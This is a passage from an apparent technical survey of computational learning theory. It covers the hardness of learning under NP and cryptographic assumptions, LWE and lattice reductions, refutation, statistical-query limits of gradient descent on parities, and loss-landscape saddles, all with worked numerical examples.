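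The same method probably cannot go much further. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) studied a version in which the short program may make a few errors. They measured the gap in program length against ℓ, the number of bits a sampler needs, besides its coin flips, to produce an example. (In the example with three people, ℓ is at most four, for the four masked bits.) The problem is NP-hard when the gap is a factor of nearly ℓ. If the underlying problem of finding a small group were still NP-hard with a gap of a large enough constant times ℓ, unsatisfiable formulas would have short interactive proofs, and the hierarchy would collapse.

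### A class built from satisfiability

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) gave the first NP-hardness result for improper learners of a class whose functions all have small circuits. They did this by limiting how many examples the learner sees.

Their class has one function for each SAT formula φ. An input consists of a formula ψ and a position i, and the function is

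f_φ(ψ, i) = bit i of the encoded solution of φ, if ψ = φ; otherwise 0.

The solution is the alphabetically first satisfying assignment. If φ is unsatisfiable, the function is 0 everywhere. The encoding is an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover the solution even when a small share of the bits are wrong. Blanc and colleagues call an input useful if its formula is φ, because inputs with any other formula have label 0.

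Suppose a formula has 1,000 variables, and a code turns its 1,000-bit solution into 4,000 bits, with a decoder that can correct errors in 1% of them. The learner has seen ten useful examples. A single example with label 1 reveals the formula, because no other formula's inputs have that label. The learner also knows ten of the 4,000 code bits. To predict the other 3,990, it has to find the solution, and knowing ten bits leaves a SAT problem that is nearly as hard as before. The data already determine every label, but computing them may take exponential time.

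If the learner gets 18,400 useful examples with positions drawn at random, on average only about 40 of the 4,000 positions remain unseen. The learner can store every input it has seen with label 1 and answer 0 to everything else. It will be right on about 99% of useful inputs without trying to satisfy the formula. The labels contain the solution, so whoever produced them had already found it. A designer who hoped that training on these labels would produce a SAT solver would instead get an accurate table of answers for one formula.

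The code is there because PAC learning tolerates small errors. Without it, a predictor that was right on 99% of the bits could still get ten of the 1,000 variables wrong, and there are more than 10²³ ways to choose which ten. The code makes it possible to recover the whole solution from any sufficiently accurate predictor. The predictor must also be efficient. Otherwise a learner could skip the search and output a predictor that searches for the solution when asked for a prediction.

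### The trade between examples and time

To state the theorem, we need a measure of how many examples are needed to learn a class when computing time is unlimited. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, parity functions on 100 bits have VC dimension 100. For each of the 100 strings with a single 1, a parity function can include or leave out the position of that 1, so all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings of these strings occur.

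The SAT-based class has VC dimension 1. A single input (φ, i) can get either label if bit i of φ's encoded solution is 1, since f_φ labels it 1 and every other function labels it 0. No two inputs can get all four labellings. If their formulas differ, no function labels both 1. If they share a formula φ, f_φ gives them the two corresponding bits of φ's encoded solution and every other function labels both 0, so at most two labellings occur.

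If a learner has unlimited time, the number of examples it needs does not depend on the number of variables. For 1% error and 99% confidence, 459 random examples are enough. If at least 1% of inputs have label 1, the sample will almost certainly include one, and the learner can then find the solution by brute force. If fewer than 1% do, always answering 0 meets the error limit.

For formulas with n variables and a small constant error, Blanc and colleagues proved the following:

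| Number of examples | Time needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | Exponential time is enough | None |
| Proportional to log n | More than any polynomial | RP and NP differ |
| At most δn | More than 2^(δn) | Randomised exponential time hypothesis |
| A larger multiple of n | Time proportional to n is enough | None |

The randomised exponential time hypothesis states that every randomised algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Under this hypothesis, increasing the data by a constant factor, from δn examples to a larger multiple of n, reduces the learning time from exponential to linear. Blanc and colleagues can also make the number of examples needed for fast learning grow as any chosen polynomial in n by replacing SAT with other NP problems whose solutions are longer, again under a suitable hardness assumption.

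Pitt and Valiant had already observed the theorem's converse. If RP equals NP, an efficient learner needs only about as many examples as a class's VC dimension, provided that an algorithm with a SAT solver can efficiently list the class's functions. Nearly all the classes that theorists study meet this condition. Blanc and colleagues showed that if RP and NP differ, an efficient learner needs more examples for some class that meets it. So RP equals NP exactly when about as many examples as the VC dimension are enough for every such class.

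The same trade-off appears when a learner predicts labels one at a time and we count its mistakes. For the 1,000-variable formula, a learner with unlimited time makes at most one mistake. It answers 0 until that is wrong, then reads the formula off that input and solves it. A fast learner that only keeps a list of inputs with label 1 can make up to 4,000 mistakes.

### How they get round the barrier

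Blanc and colleagues prove the lower bounds by showing how to solve SAT with a fast learner that needs few examples. Suppose the learner needs ten examples. Given a formula, we pick ten random positions in the code. We don't know the correct labels, since they come from the solution we are looking for, so we try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. For each one, we run the learner, use its predictor to predict all 4,000 code bits, decode them into an assignment and check this against the formula. If the formula is satisfiable, one of the 1,024 guesses is correct, and on that guess the learner probably returns a predictor whose predictions are accurate enough to decode. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no assignment passes the check, so the procedure has no false positives.

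The number of guesses doubles with each additional example. With log₂ n examples there are only n guesses, so the procedure is efficient. With 1,000 examples there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ guesses, as many as there are assignments to the 1,000 variables, so guessing has no advantage over searching for the solution directly.

This is also how the proof avoids the 2008 barrier. Its reduction is the kind in the second row of the earlier table, which sends the learner all the questions at once. But Applebaum and colleagues assumed that a reduction must work for learners that draw any polynomial number of examples. The sampler must then keep producing correctly labelled examples, and running it backwards predicts the labels. Blanc and colleagues only need one small batch of guessed labels to match the true ones by luck. Their reduction must fail for learners that use many more examples, because otherwise the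 hierarchy would collapse.

The distribution in this proof is artificial because every example contains the same formula. Blanc and colleagues therefore built a second class, in which each label depends only on the part of the input that gives a position. Every example is equally informative, and they proved a similar tradeoff for inputs drawn uniformly at random. For this class, the extra examples have to outnumber the roughly n examples that identify the function, so they started from NP problems with solutions much longer than n bits.

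Both versions still concern a worst-case target. A learner with a good SAT solver would need only a few examples whenever the solver can handle the formula, and solvers handle many formulas with far more than 1,000 variables. For the remaining formulas, more data removes the difficulty. The 3-CNF learner similarly used more data to reduce computation, and developers with large datasets do this routinely. However, no amount of data removes the hardness that follows from cryptographic assumptions.

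## When hardness reaches the examples actually drawn

Cryptographic assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP and support stronger conclusions. They imply that there are learning problems on which every efficient learner fails, whatever form its predictor takes, even when a short program generates the examples.

### Functions with a secret key

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each key, that anyone with the key can compute quickly. If the key is random and secret, no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs from random bits. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such families from pseudorandom generators, and later researchers showed how to build the generators from any one-way function.

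In the paper that introduced PAC learning, Valiant observed that such functions cannot be learned efficiently. Suppose an efficient learner sees random inputs with one-bit labels and outputs a predictor that is right on 51% of new inputs. If the labels were coin tosses, any predictor would be right about half the time, because the training labels would carry no information about new ones. A test on 100,000 new inputs separates 51% from 50% by more than six standard deviations. Running the learner and then this test would therefore distinguish the function from coin tosses, which the definition rules out.

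The inputs in this argument are uniformly random, and the learner may output any efficient predictor. The key is also random, which is necessary for every learner to fail. With a 128-bit key, 150 examples are typically enough to rule out every key but one, but nobody knows how to find that key with much less work than trying all 2¹²⁸.

Blum, Furst and colleagues proved a converse in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*. If a class is hard to learn when both the target and the inputs are random, it can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. The generator uses some of its random bits to pick a target and the rest to pick *m* inputs, then outputs the inputs followed by their labels. Once *m* exceeds the number of bits used to pick the target, the output is longer than the random string that produced it. Anyone who could tell this output from true randomness could also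 predict labels, which would contradict the assumed hardness. One-way functions therefore exist exactly when some learning problem is hard in this average-case sense.

Kearns and Valiant used public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can pick a random bit, encrypt it, and label the ciphertext with that bit, as many times as a learner needs. A predictor trained on these examples would guess the bit inside a new ciphertext, which breaks the encryption. Any class that contains the decryption functions is therefore hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant showed this for Boolean formulas, shallow threshold circuits and finite automata, using encryption based on factoring and related problems.

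The hard inputs in their proof are ciphertexts, and the same class may be easy on other inputs. The 3-term DNF for the training set built earlier from a 2,759-vertex graph is an extreme case. Each of its terms contains more than 1,800 variables, so a uniformly random input satisfies a given term with probability below 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁰, and a learner that always answers 0 is almost never wrong on such inputs. More generally, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* describes a method that ignores long terms and learns DNF formulas on uniform inputs in time n^O(log(n/ε)). The best known method for arbitrary distributions takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n.

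### Parity with noise

Parity is hard even on uniform inputs if some labels are wrong. The four-bit example from the first section had the hidden set 1, 3 and 4. Suppose the label of 1100 arrives flipped:

| Input | True label | Label received | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ = 0 |
| 0110 | 1 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | 0 | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 1101 | 0 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

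Adding the first equation to the last now gives s₄ = 0. Then s₃ = 0, s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 1, so elimination returns the set {1, 2}. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so one wrong label has reduced the predictor's accuracy to chance.

More examples would show that some labels contradict each other, but not which ones are wrong. With 100 bits and 10% of labels wrong, we could draw batches of 100 examples until one has no errors. About one batch in 38,000 has none, which is feasible for a computer. With 1,000 bits, we would need batches of 1,000 examples, and only about one in 6 × 10⁴⁵ has no errors.

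Adding equations together does not solve this problem. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of 50 labels is right with probability 0.500007, and each further label brings that probability closer to one half. In *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, a revised version of a 2005 paper, Regev (2024) describes the best improvement he knew of, an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. The algorithm collects enough equations to isolate one bit by adding only about √n of them. It takes 2^O(n/log n) time, slightly less than exponential. Regev also notes that a number of equations proportional to n is usually enough to determine the hidden set, so the obstacle is computation.

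Noisy parity is a random version of decoding a linear code, which is NP-hard in the worst case, as *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) notes. But no known proof shows that this worst-case hardness carries over to the random version.

Learning may be hard even without noise. Blum and colleagues proposed choosing two disjoint sets of about log n positions each, then adding the parity of one set to the majority vote of the other. With 1,024 bits, the label depends on only about 20, but there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose the two sets. They believed that predicting this function even slightly better than chance on uniform inputs would require profoundly new ideas. The fastest general method for functions of k relevant bits takes roughly n^(0.6k) steps, which is about 10³⁶ in this example.

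### From every lattice to random equations

Regev based the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), a close relative of noisy parity, on a worst-case assumption. LWE replaces arithmetic modulo 2 with arithmetic modulo a larger prime p, and its errors are usually small compared with p. For example, if p = 17 and the secret is (3, 5), the input (2, 4) has the exact label 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17, but the learner might see 10.

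A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, like the corners of a slanted grid. In hundreds of dimensions, finding a short nonzero lattice vector seems very hard if the given basis vectors are long and nearly parallel. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE equations would give an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates the length of the shortest nonzero vector in *every* lattice. For the parameters he used in encryption, the estimate would be within a factor of about n^1.5, where n is the dimension. The same holds for finding n short, independent lattice vectors.

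The reduction goes as follows:

1. Make a large batch of random lattice vectors that are extremely long. This is easy for any lattice.
2. Write each vector as a combination of the basis and take its coefficients modulo p. These coefficients are the inputs of the LWE equations.
3. Take a point x near the dual lattice, which consists of the points whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. Round the inner product of x with each long vector and reduce it modulo p. These are the labels.
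4. Run the LWE solver on the equations. The secret it finds gives the coefficients, modulo p, of the dual point nearest to x, and a standard procedure recovers that point.
5. Use this nearest-point finder in a quantum computation that produces lattice vectors less than half as long. Repeat from step 2 with the shorter vectors, about 3n times in all.

The grid of whole-number points in the plane, which is its own dual, illustrates where the noise comes from. Let x be (3.01, 5.02), whose nearest grid point is (3, 5), and take the lattice vector (19, 38). The vector's coefficients are (2, 4) modulo 17. Its inner product with x is 247.95, which rounds to 248, so the label is 10 modulo 17. These coefficients and this label form the noisy equation above. If x were exactly (3, 5), the label would be 9, and Gaussian elimination could solve the equations.

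This argument works for any lattice, however awkward. The long vectors spread over so many of the lattice's cells that their coefficients modulo p are almost uniformly random, so a solver that works only on random equations is enough.

Step 5 needs a quantum computer because a nearest-point finder seems useless on an ordinary one. To create a point near the lattice, we would pick a lattice point and shift it slightly, so we would already know the answer. A quantum computer can use the finder to erase its record of the chosen point, which leaves a state that yields a shorter vector when measured. Chris Peikert later removed the quantum step, but his version covers only the shortest-vector problem and needs either an exponentially large p or a less standard assumption.

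Regev's proof needs p to be larger than 2√n, so it doesn't cover noisy parity, where p is 2. It also doesn't connect learning to SAT, because approximating the shortest vector to within a factor of √n or more is not NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, and Regev's factor is larger than that. The hardness of these lattice problems is a separate conjecture, which has held up so far. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes the LWE assumption it uses as consistent with the state of the art, since the fastest known algorithms for the shortest-vector problem take exponential time.

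### Halfspaces and small networks

A halfspace is the function computed by a single threshold node. Linear programming can learn one halfspace from correct labels. Hardness results for learning an intersection (an AND) of several halfspaces covered only proper learners until *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov, 2006) extended them to all efficient learners.

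One of their proofs starts from an encryption scheme that Regev built on LWE. The private key is a secret s, and the public key is a list of noisy equations about s. To encrypt 0, the sender adds up a random subset of the equations; to encrypt 1, the sender does the same and then adds p/2, rounded, to the right-hand side. Someone who knows s can subtract the exact value and see whether the remainder is near 0 or near p/2. Both ciphertexts look like random numbers to everyone else.

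Intersections of halfspaces cannot compute this decryption function on every input. Klivans and Sherstov therefore chose an unusual distribution whose inputs already contain part of the calculation. On those inputs, an AND of quadratic threshold functions can decrypt. Adding the product of each pair of coordinates as a new coordinate turns these functions into halfspaces, the same trick that made Blum and Rivest's data easy. Adding further coordinates then makes the number of halfspaces small compared with the dimension.

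An efficient learner for intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions, for any fixed ε above zero, would solve lattice problems that most researchers consider intractable. The same is true of an efficient learner for depth-2 networks of majority gates. Letting the learner represent its hypothesis differently does not help, because any accurate, efficient predictor would break the encryption used in the proof.

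More recent work studies simpler inputs. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* shows that learning a single halfspace on Gaussian inputs is hard if a continuous version of LWE is hard. Linear programming can learn a halfspace efficiently when the labels are correct, so such a result must involve labels that no halfspace fits perfectly.

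Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, claims that ReLU networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn when inputs are drawn uniformly from a finite grid and no labels are wrong. The construction uses rounding instead of noise, computing each label from secret linear measurements after rounding away most of their detail. Earlier proofs for rounding with a modulus of polynomial size had to fix the number of examples in advance, whereas Qian's parameters work for any polynomial number. The work is a preprint, and the computer-checked part of its long proof covers only one theorem. If the proof is right, a wide network could fit any training set from this source with one extra ReLU unit per example, but no efficient training method could reliably find a fit that predicts well on new examples.

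### Learning and the refutation of random formulas

Klivans and Sherstov could not directly prove that DNF formulas are hard to learn, because the decryption functions they used contain parity. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz developed another method in 2013, based on the difficulty of recognising that a random formula is unsatisfiable.

Random 3-SAT formulas with many more than 4.26 clauses per variable are almost never satisfiable, but it may be hard to *refute* them, which means showing that no assignment satisfies them. A refutation algorithm has to identify most random formulas as unsatisfiable and must never call a satisfiable one unsatisfiable. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no efficient algorithm can do this for random 3-SAT when the number of clauses is a constant multiple of the number of variables.

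We can turn refutation into learning by treating each constraint as an input and the unknown assignment as the target function. For example, the equation x₁ + x₄ + x₇ = 1 becomes the input {1, 4, 7} with label 1. A learner should succeed if some assignment satisfies all the equations, since that assignment labels every input correctly, but no learner can succeed if the right-hand sides are coin tosses.

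*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) gives a short counting proof of the second claim. If the learner's training examples and random choices amount to 1,000 bits, it can output at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different predictors. The chance that a given predictor gets at least 60% of 100,000 random labels right is below e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so the chance that any of them does is below e⁻¹³⁰⁰. We can therefore train on a small sample of the constraints, test on all of them, and declare the system random if the predictor does badly.

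Gaussian elimination can easily show that a random system of parity equations in n variables has no perfect solution. To rule out solutions that violate even a small constant share of the equations, the best algorithms Daniely knew of need about n^(K/2) equations, where K is the number of variables in each. Assuming the problem is hard with fewer equations, he proved that no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance on data that some halfspace labels almost perfectly.

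These assumptions are newer than the lattice ones. Daniely reports that Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted the original one, from 2013, about a year later. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz then based the hardness of learning DNF formulas on random K-SAT instead. For the parity version, Daniely cites proofs that several large families of algorithms fail, but the proofs do not cover every efficient algorithm.

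Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning versus Refutation*, proved that for every class, efficient PAC learning is equivalent to refuting systems whose constraints may be arbitrary but whose right-hand sides are random. A learner that needs m examples can be used to refute a system of 10m equations by training it on m random picks and having it predict the right-hand side of one more. If the system has a solution, the prediction is right at least two-thirds of the time. If the right-hand sides are random, it is right at most 60% of the time, even counting the cases where the test equation was also in the training sample. Repeating the procedure distinguishes the two cases reliably.

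In the other direction, suppose we have a refuter that can tell true labels from random ones. As we replace the true labels with random ones, one at a time, the refuter's average answer has to change, so at a random position it gives slight evidence about the next label. We guess that label, fill in the later ones at random and run the refuter. If it reports a contradiction, we reverse the guess. With n equations, this beats chance by only about 1/(3n), but a technique called boosting can combine many weak predictors into an accurate one.

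Unlike the argument from pseudorandom functions, the argument from refutation does not identify a distribution on which learners fail. A refuter must avoid false alarms on *every* satisfiable system, so a learner might fail only on rare systems that have a solution but look random.

### Heuristica

Could P ≠ NP be true while all realistic data is easy to learn from? In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that are consistent with what complexity theorists can prove. In "Heuristica", NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, so hard instances exist but efficient processes almost never produce them. Nanashima (2023), in *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland*, sets out what each world would mean for learning functions with small circuits:

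| World | NP problems | Cryptography | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy | None | Easy for every distribution |
| Heuristica | Hard only in the worst case | None | Easy if an efficient program generates the inputs |
| Pessiland | Hard on average | No one-way functions | Easy on average, if efficient programs generate targets and inputs |
| Minicrypt | Hard on average | One-way functions but no public-key encryption | Hard |
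| Cryptomania | Hard on average | Public-key encryption | Hard |

In 2021, Hirahara and Nanashima proved the theorem in the Heuristica row. It is surprising because a PAC learner must succeed on every target, which average-case algorithms normally don't guarantee. The learner does not need to know which program generates the inputs. The theorem even covers agnostic learning, where no small circuit fits all the labels and the learner must do nearly as well as the best small circuit.

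The theorem requires that the average-case algorithms for NP never give a wrong answer, though they may sometimes answer "don't know", and that an efficient program generates the inputs. Hirahara and Nanashima also showed that standard proof techniques cannot remove the second condition. They constructed an artificial setting in which NP is easy on average, yet learning is infeasible on some distributions that no efficient program can generate.

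A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore not show that there are hard learning problems with efficiently generated inputs. Most people who use encryption implicitly assume that we live in Cryptomania, where such problems exist.

Liu, Mazor and Pass found in *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption* that the difference between Minicrypt and Cryptomania can also be expressed in terms of learning. They consider only "computationally shallow" problems, whose shortest description does not get much longer if a fast program must be able to expand it. One-way functions exist exactly when some of these problems are hard for learners that see only examples, and public-key encryption exists exactly when some stay hard even if the learner can read the code that generates the examples. They call shallow problems "natural" because other problems are rare and hard to find, but the term does not refer to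 natural language or photographs.

### Which real data looks like this

Some real data resembles the hard distributions. A model that could predict messages from their ciphertexts without the key, or predict the next output of a secure random-number generator, would in effect have broken the cryptography. So would a model that could recover an unguessable password from its hash, a fingerprint that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Predicting the hash from the password can be easy, because the hash function is public and can be built into the learner. A learner that starts without it might still fail to discover it from examples.

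Ordinary text contains a few such strings. They presumably make up a tiny share of most collections, so a predictor can get all of them wrong and still have a low average error.

How hard it is to learn to label photographs depends on the labels as well as the images. If someone labeled each photograph by applying a pseudorandom function with a secret key to its pixels, no efficient learner could predict the labels of new photographs. But if the labels for the same images record whether there is a dog in the picture, neural networks learn them well.

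Success at recognizing dogs does not show that every useful label is learnable, and no theorem guarantees it. To prove that an ordinary task is hard, someone would have to turn lattice problems, or other problems assumed to be hard, into examples distributed like that task's data. No known reduction does this for everyday text or photographs with the labels people normally give them.

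## What gradient descent fails to learn, and what structure makes tasks learnable

The hardness results so far apply to wide classes of learners, and most rest on unproven assumptions. Developers train neural networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the average error. Because this is one specific method, theorists can prove that it fails on some tasks without assuming anything about P, NP or cryptography. The standard example is parity without noise, which Gaussian elimination learns easily.

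### How little a gradient reveals about a parity

A parity function labels an n-bit string +1 if the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is even and −1 if it is odd. The product of two different parity functions is itself a parity, over the positions that belong to exactly one of the two hidden sets. On uniformly random inputs, this product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Its average is therefore zero, so any two distinct parities are uncorrelated.

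Let p(x) be a network's output, h(x) the correct label and g(x) the rate at which the output changes with one particular weight. For the squared error ½(p − h)², the gradient for that weight is

average of p(x)·g(x) − average of h(x)·g(x).

Only the second average depends on the hidden set. It measures the correlation between h and g, and a single g cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets. The squared correlations of g with all 2ⁿ parities add up to the average of g², just as the squared coordinates of a vector add up to its squared length. If g stays between −1 and 1, this total is at most 1, so the mean squared correlation is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set is therefore typically about 2^(−n/2) or less.

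We can check this by hand with two bits. Let g be 1 on the input 00 and 0 on the other three inputs. All four parities give 00 the label +1, so each has a correlation of ¼ with g. The squares of these correlations add up to ¼, which is also the average of g².

A learner that estimates the gradient from b random examples makes a sampling error of about 1/√b, so it needs around 2ⁿ examples before the signal stands out:

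| Bits | Typical signal | Examples needed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10³⁰ |

At 100 bits, rounding alone would hide the signal. A 32-bit floating-point number close to 1 cannot register a change smaller than about 10⁻⁷.

This argument holds for networks of any size or design, because g can be any bounded function. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) prove a version for the whole gradient. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLUs, which is enough to represent any parity on n bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

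### Kearns's theorem

The calculation above covers one gradient at one setting of the weights. Michael Kearns's statistical query model, which *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys, extends it to a whole training run. A statistical query learner has no access to individual examples. It specifies a function of the input and label and a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of that function's true average. Each coordinate of a gradient is an average of this kind.

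Kearns proved that no statistical query learner can learn parities with polynomially many queries and a tolerance no smaller than one over a polynomial. To see why, suppose the learner always receives the average of the correct answers over all parities. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each such answer is outside the tolerance for fewer than one parity in 10²⁴. After a trillion queries, all the answers are still within tolerance for all but about one parity in a trillion. Any two parities disagree on half of all inputs, so the learner's predictor can match only a tiny fraction of those that remain.

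Reyzin's survey gives a later lower bound of (2ⁿτ² − 1)/2 queries. For n = 100 bits and a tolerance τ of 0.001, this is about 6 × 10²³. For 30 bits at the same tolerance it is about 540, while a single gradient of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' 30-bit network has more than 9,000 coordinates. The bound therefore doesn't by itself explain why their training stalled at 30 bits. It holds even for a learner that chooses the best possible queries, whereas an ordinary network's derivatives are not designed to test for particular parities.

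Any class that contains many parities is also hard for statistical query learners. A decision tree with 1,023 yes-or-no tests can compute the parity of any ten bits, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten bits out of 1,024. Therefore, no efficient statistical query learner exists for decision trees or DNF formulas.

Gaussian elimination can nearly always find a parity on 100 bits from about 110 random examples. It treats each example as an exact equation, and averaging destroys that information. Methods that learn from averages therefore fail on a task that is otherwise easy. But Kearns also proved that any efficient statistical query learner, which learns from averages, can be converted into one that tolerates randomly flipped labels, which would ruin elimination.

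### Batch size and precision

In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Whether Kearns's theorem covers it depends on the batch size b and on ρ, the precision of the gradient. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found the two conditions:

- If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the number of steps times the number of weights, stochastic gradient descent can learn nothing that statistical queries cannot.
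- If bρ is below 1/8, some network trained this way can imitate any efficient learner, including Gaussian elimination.

At a precision of 0.001, the first condition requires batches of well over a million examples, and the second holds for batches of fewer than 125. Neither result covers batches of a few thousand.

Small batches help because a precise average can reveal a single example. In a batch of four, the share of examples that start with a 1 must be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, so an average with an error below 1/8 gives the exact count. The learner extends the starting string bit by bit, using a fresh batch each time, until exactly one example in a batch matches it. Further averages over that batch then give the example's remaining bits and its label. Once the learner has extracted enough examples, it can run elimination on them.

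The network in this proof is in effect a computer program written into specially designed starting weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, had already proved a similar result for batches of one. They concede there may be no practical reason to replace an ordinary algorithm with such a network. They conjecture that networks with random starting weights do fail, even without noise or rounding, on any target that has almost no correlation with a typical random network.

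### The same failure on smooth inputs

Most real data look nothing like uniformly random bits, but gradient descent can fail in the same way on smoother inputs. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, and the label is cos(w·x) for a hidden vector w of length 10. Along the direction of w, the label completes a full cycle every 0.63 units, while the inputs spread over several units, so the label's positive and negative values cancel almost exactly when averaged. For two perpendicular choices of w, the average product of the labels is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so these targets are almost as uncorrelated as parities. If w has length 1, the average product is 0.37 and this obstacle disappears.

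Lewis, Gilboa and McClean (2025) prove in *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* that gradient methods need exponentially many gradient samples to learn functions of this kind on Gaussian, generalised Gaussian and logistic inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the number grows exponentially in the dimension or the squared length of w, whichever is smaller. They also describe an earlier result, for different parameters, that no efficient classical algorithm can learn such functions on Gaussian inputs if the labels contain a little noise and lattice problems are hard. A target can therefore be hard to learn even when its inputs follow a natural distribution.

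The paper's quantum algorithm learns the functions with polynomially many queries, but these queries require a quantum state that holds all the labelled inputs in superposition, which ordinary training data does not provide.

### Hard targets without bad local minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have hard targets even when gradient descent does not get stuck in a local minimum. At such a minimum, no small change to the weights reduces the error, though much better weights exist elsewhere. Local minima are an obvious explanation for failures like these, but the result shows that hard targets don't require them.

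They study tree tensor networks, in which each node holds a table of trainable numbers, receives a vector from each of its children and passes one vector to its parent. If we write the bit 0 as (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1), a node can compute the parity of two bits with a 2 × 2 × 2 table whose entries are 1 where the output matches the parity of the two inputs and 0 elsewhere. A balanced tree of n − 1 such nodes computes the parity of n bits. A node can also use a table that ignores one of its inputs, so the trees can represent the parity of any subset of the bits, and Kearns's theorem applies to them.

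The main theorem concerns the average squared error over all inputs, for any target the tree can represent. By this theorem, every local minimum is a global minimum with zero error, provided that the weights have minimum norm, meaning that no other weights computing the same function have a smaller sum of squares. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps starts at minimum-norm weights, the weights continue to have minimum norm. Without this condition, bad local minima can exist. Furman and colleagues construct one in a small tree where the squared weights add up to 14, although another set with a total of 8 computes the same function. Even from there, a path leads to lower error without the error ever rising, but the error is constant along its first stretch.

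They suggest that the difficulty instead comes from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. For the parity of all n bits, one saddle is the point where every table entry is ½. The tree then gives "even" and "odd" the same score on every input. The output of a bottom node with equal entries does not depend on its two input bits, and a tree whose output does not depend on every bit is uncorrelated with the parity of all n. The error therefore falls only if all n/2 bottom nodes and the top node change together.

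Furman and colleagues prove that moving the weights a small distance r from this saddle reduces the error by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so halving the distance divides this bound by 131,072. At an ordinary saddle, where the error falls with the square of the distance, halving the distance divides the reduction by four.

The proof assistant Lean has verified the theorem about local minima and a second theorem, that the gradient can vanish at a non-optimal point only where some node is using less than its full capacity. The bound for the parity saddle has an ordinary written proof. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true exponent is n − 1, which would mean that every node in the tree has to change at once, and they have checked this numerically for 4 and 8 bits. They also conjecture that other hard targets produce similar saddles.

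They have not proved that training comes near the parity saddle or how long it would stay there. Their discussion of stochastic gradient descent relies on a simplified model of the noise. The saddle also belongs to a single known function, the parity of all n bits, whereas Kearns's theorem applies only when the set of positions is unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. Some ordinary neural networks have bad local minima, so the safest conclusion is that a target can be hard to learn without them.

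### Targets that can be learned in stages

Parities are easier to learn when the hidden set is small. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, so the typical signal is about 0.0025, and a few hundred thousand examples are enough to detect it. With ten positions there are 1.7 × 10¹³ choices, and the signal falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Abbe and Sandon prove that noisy gradient descent on the full distribution can learn the parity of k random positions in polynomially many steps only if k stays constant as n grows.

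Elimination can also be made to use less data when the hidden set is small. If three of 1,000 positions matter, we can pick 100 positions at random and look for a parity on those alone, which takes far fewer equations. The 100 include all three hidden positions about once in 1,000 tries, so we keep drawing new sets of 100 until a solution fits. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* shows that this approach needs on the order of n^(1 − 1/k)·log n examples when k of n positions matter.

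Gradient descent does much better if parts of the target correlate with the label on their own. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that a parity is a product of bits, and compare two targets on 100 bits:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

In the first, no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the label, so a learner has to find the right triple among 161,700. In the second, x₁ has a correlation of 1 with the label and every other single bit has none. Once the network has picked out x₁, only 99 products of x₁ with another bit remain, and x₁x₂ stands out among them. That leaves 98 candidates for the third bit, for a total of 297 candidates across the three steps.

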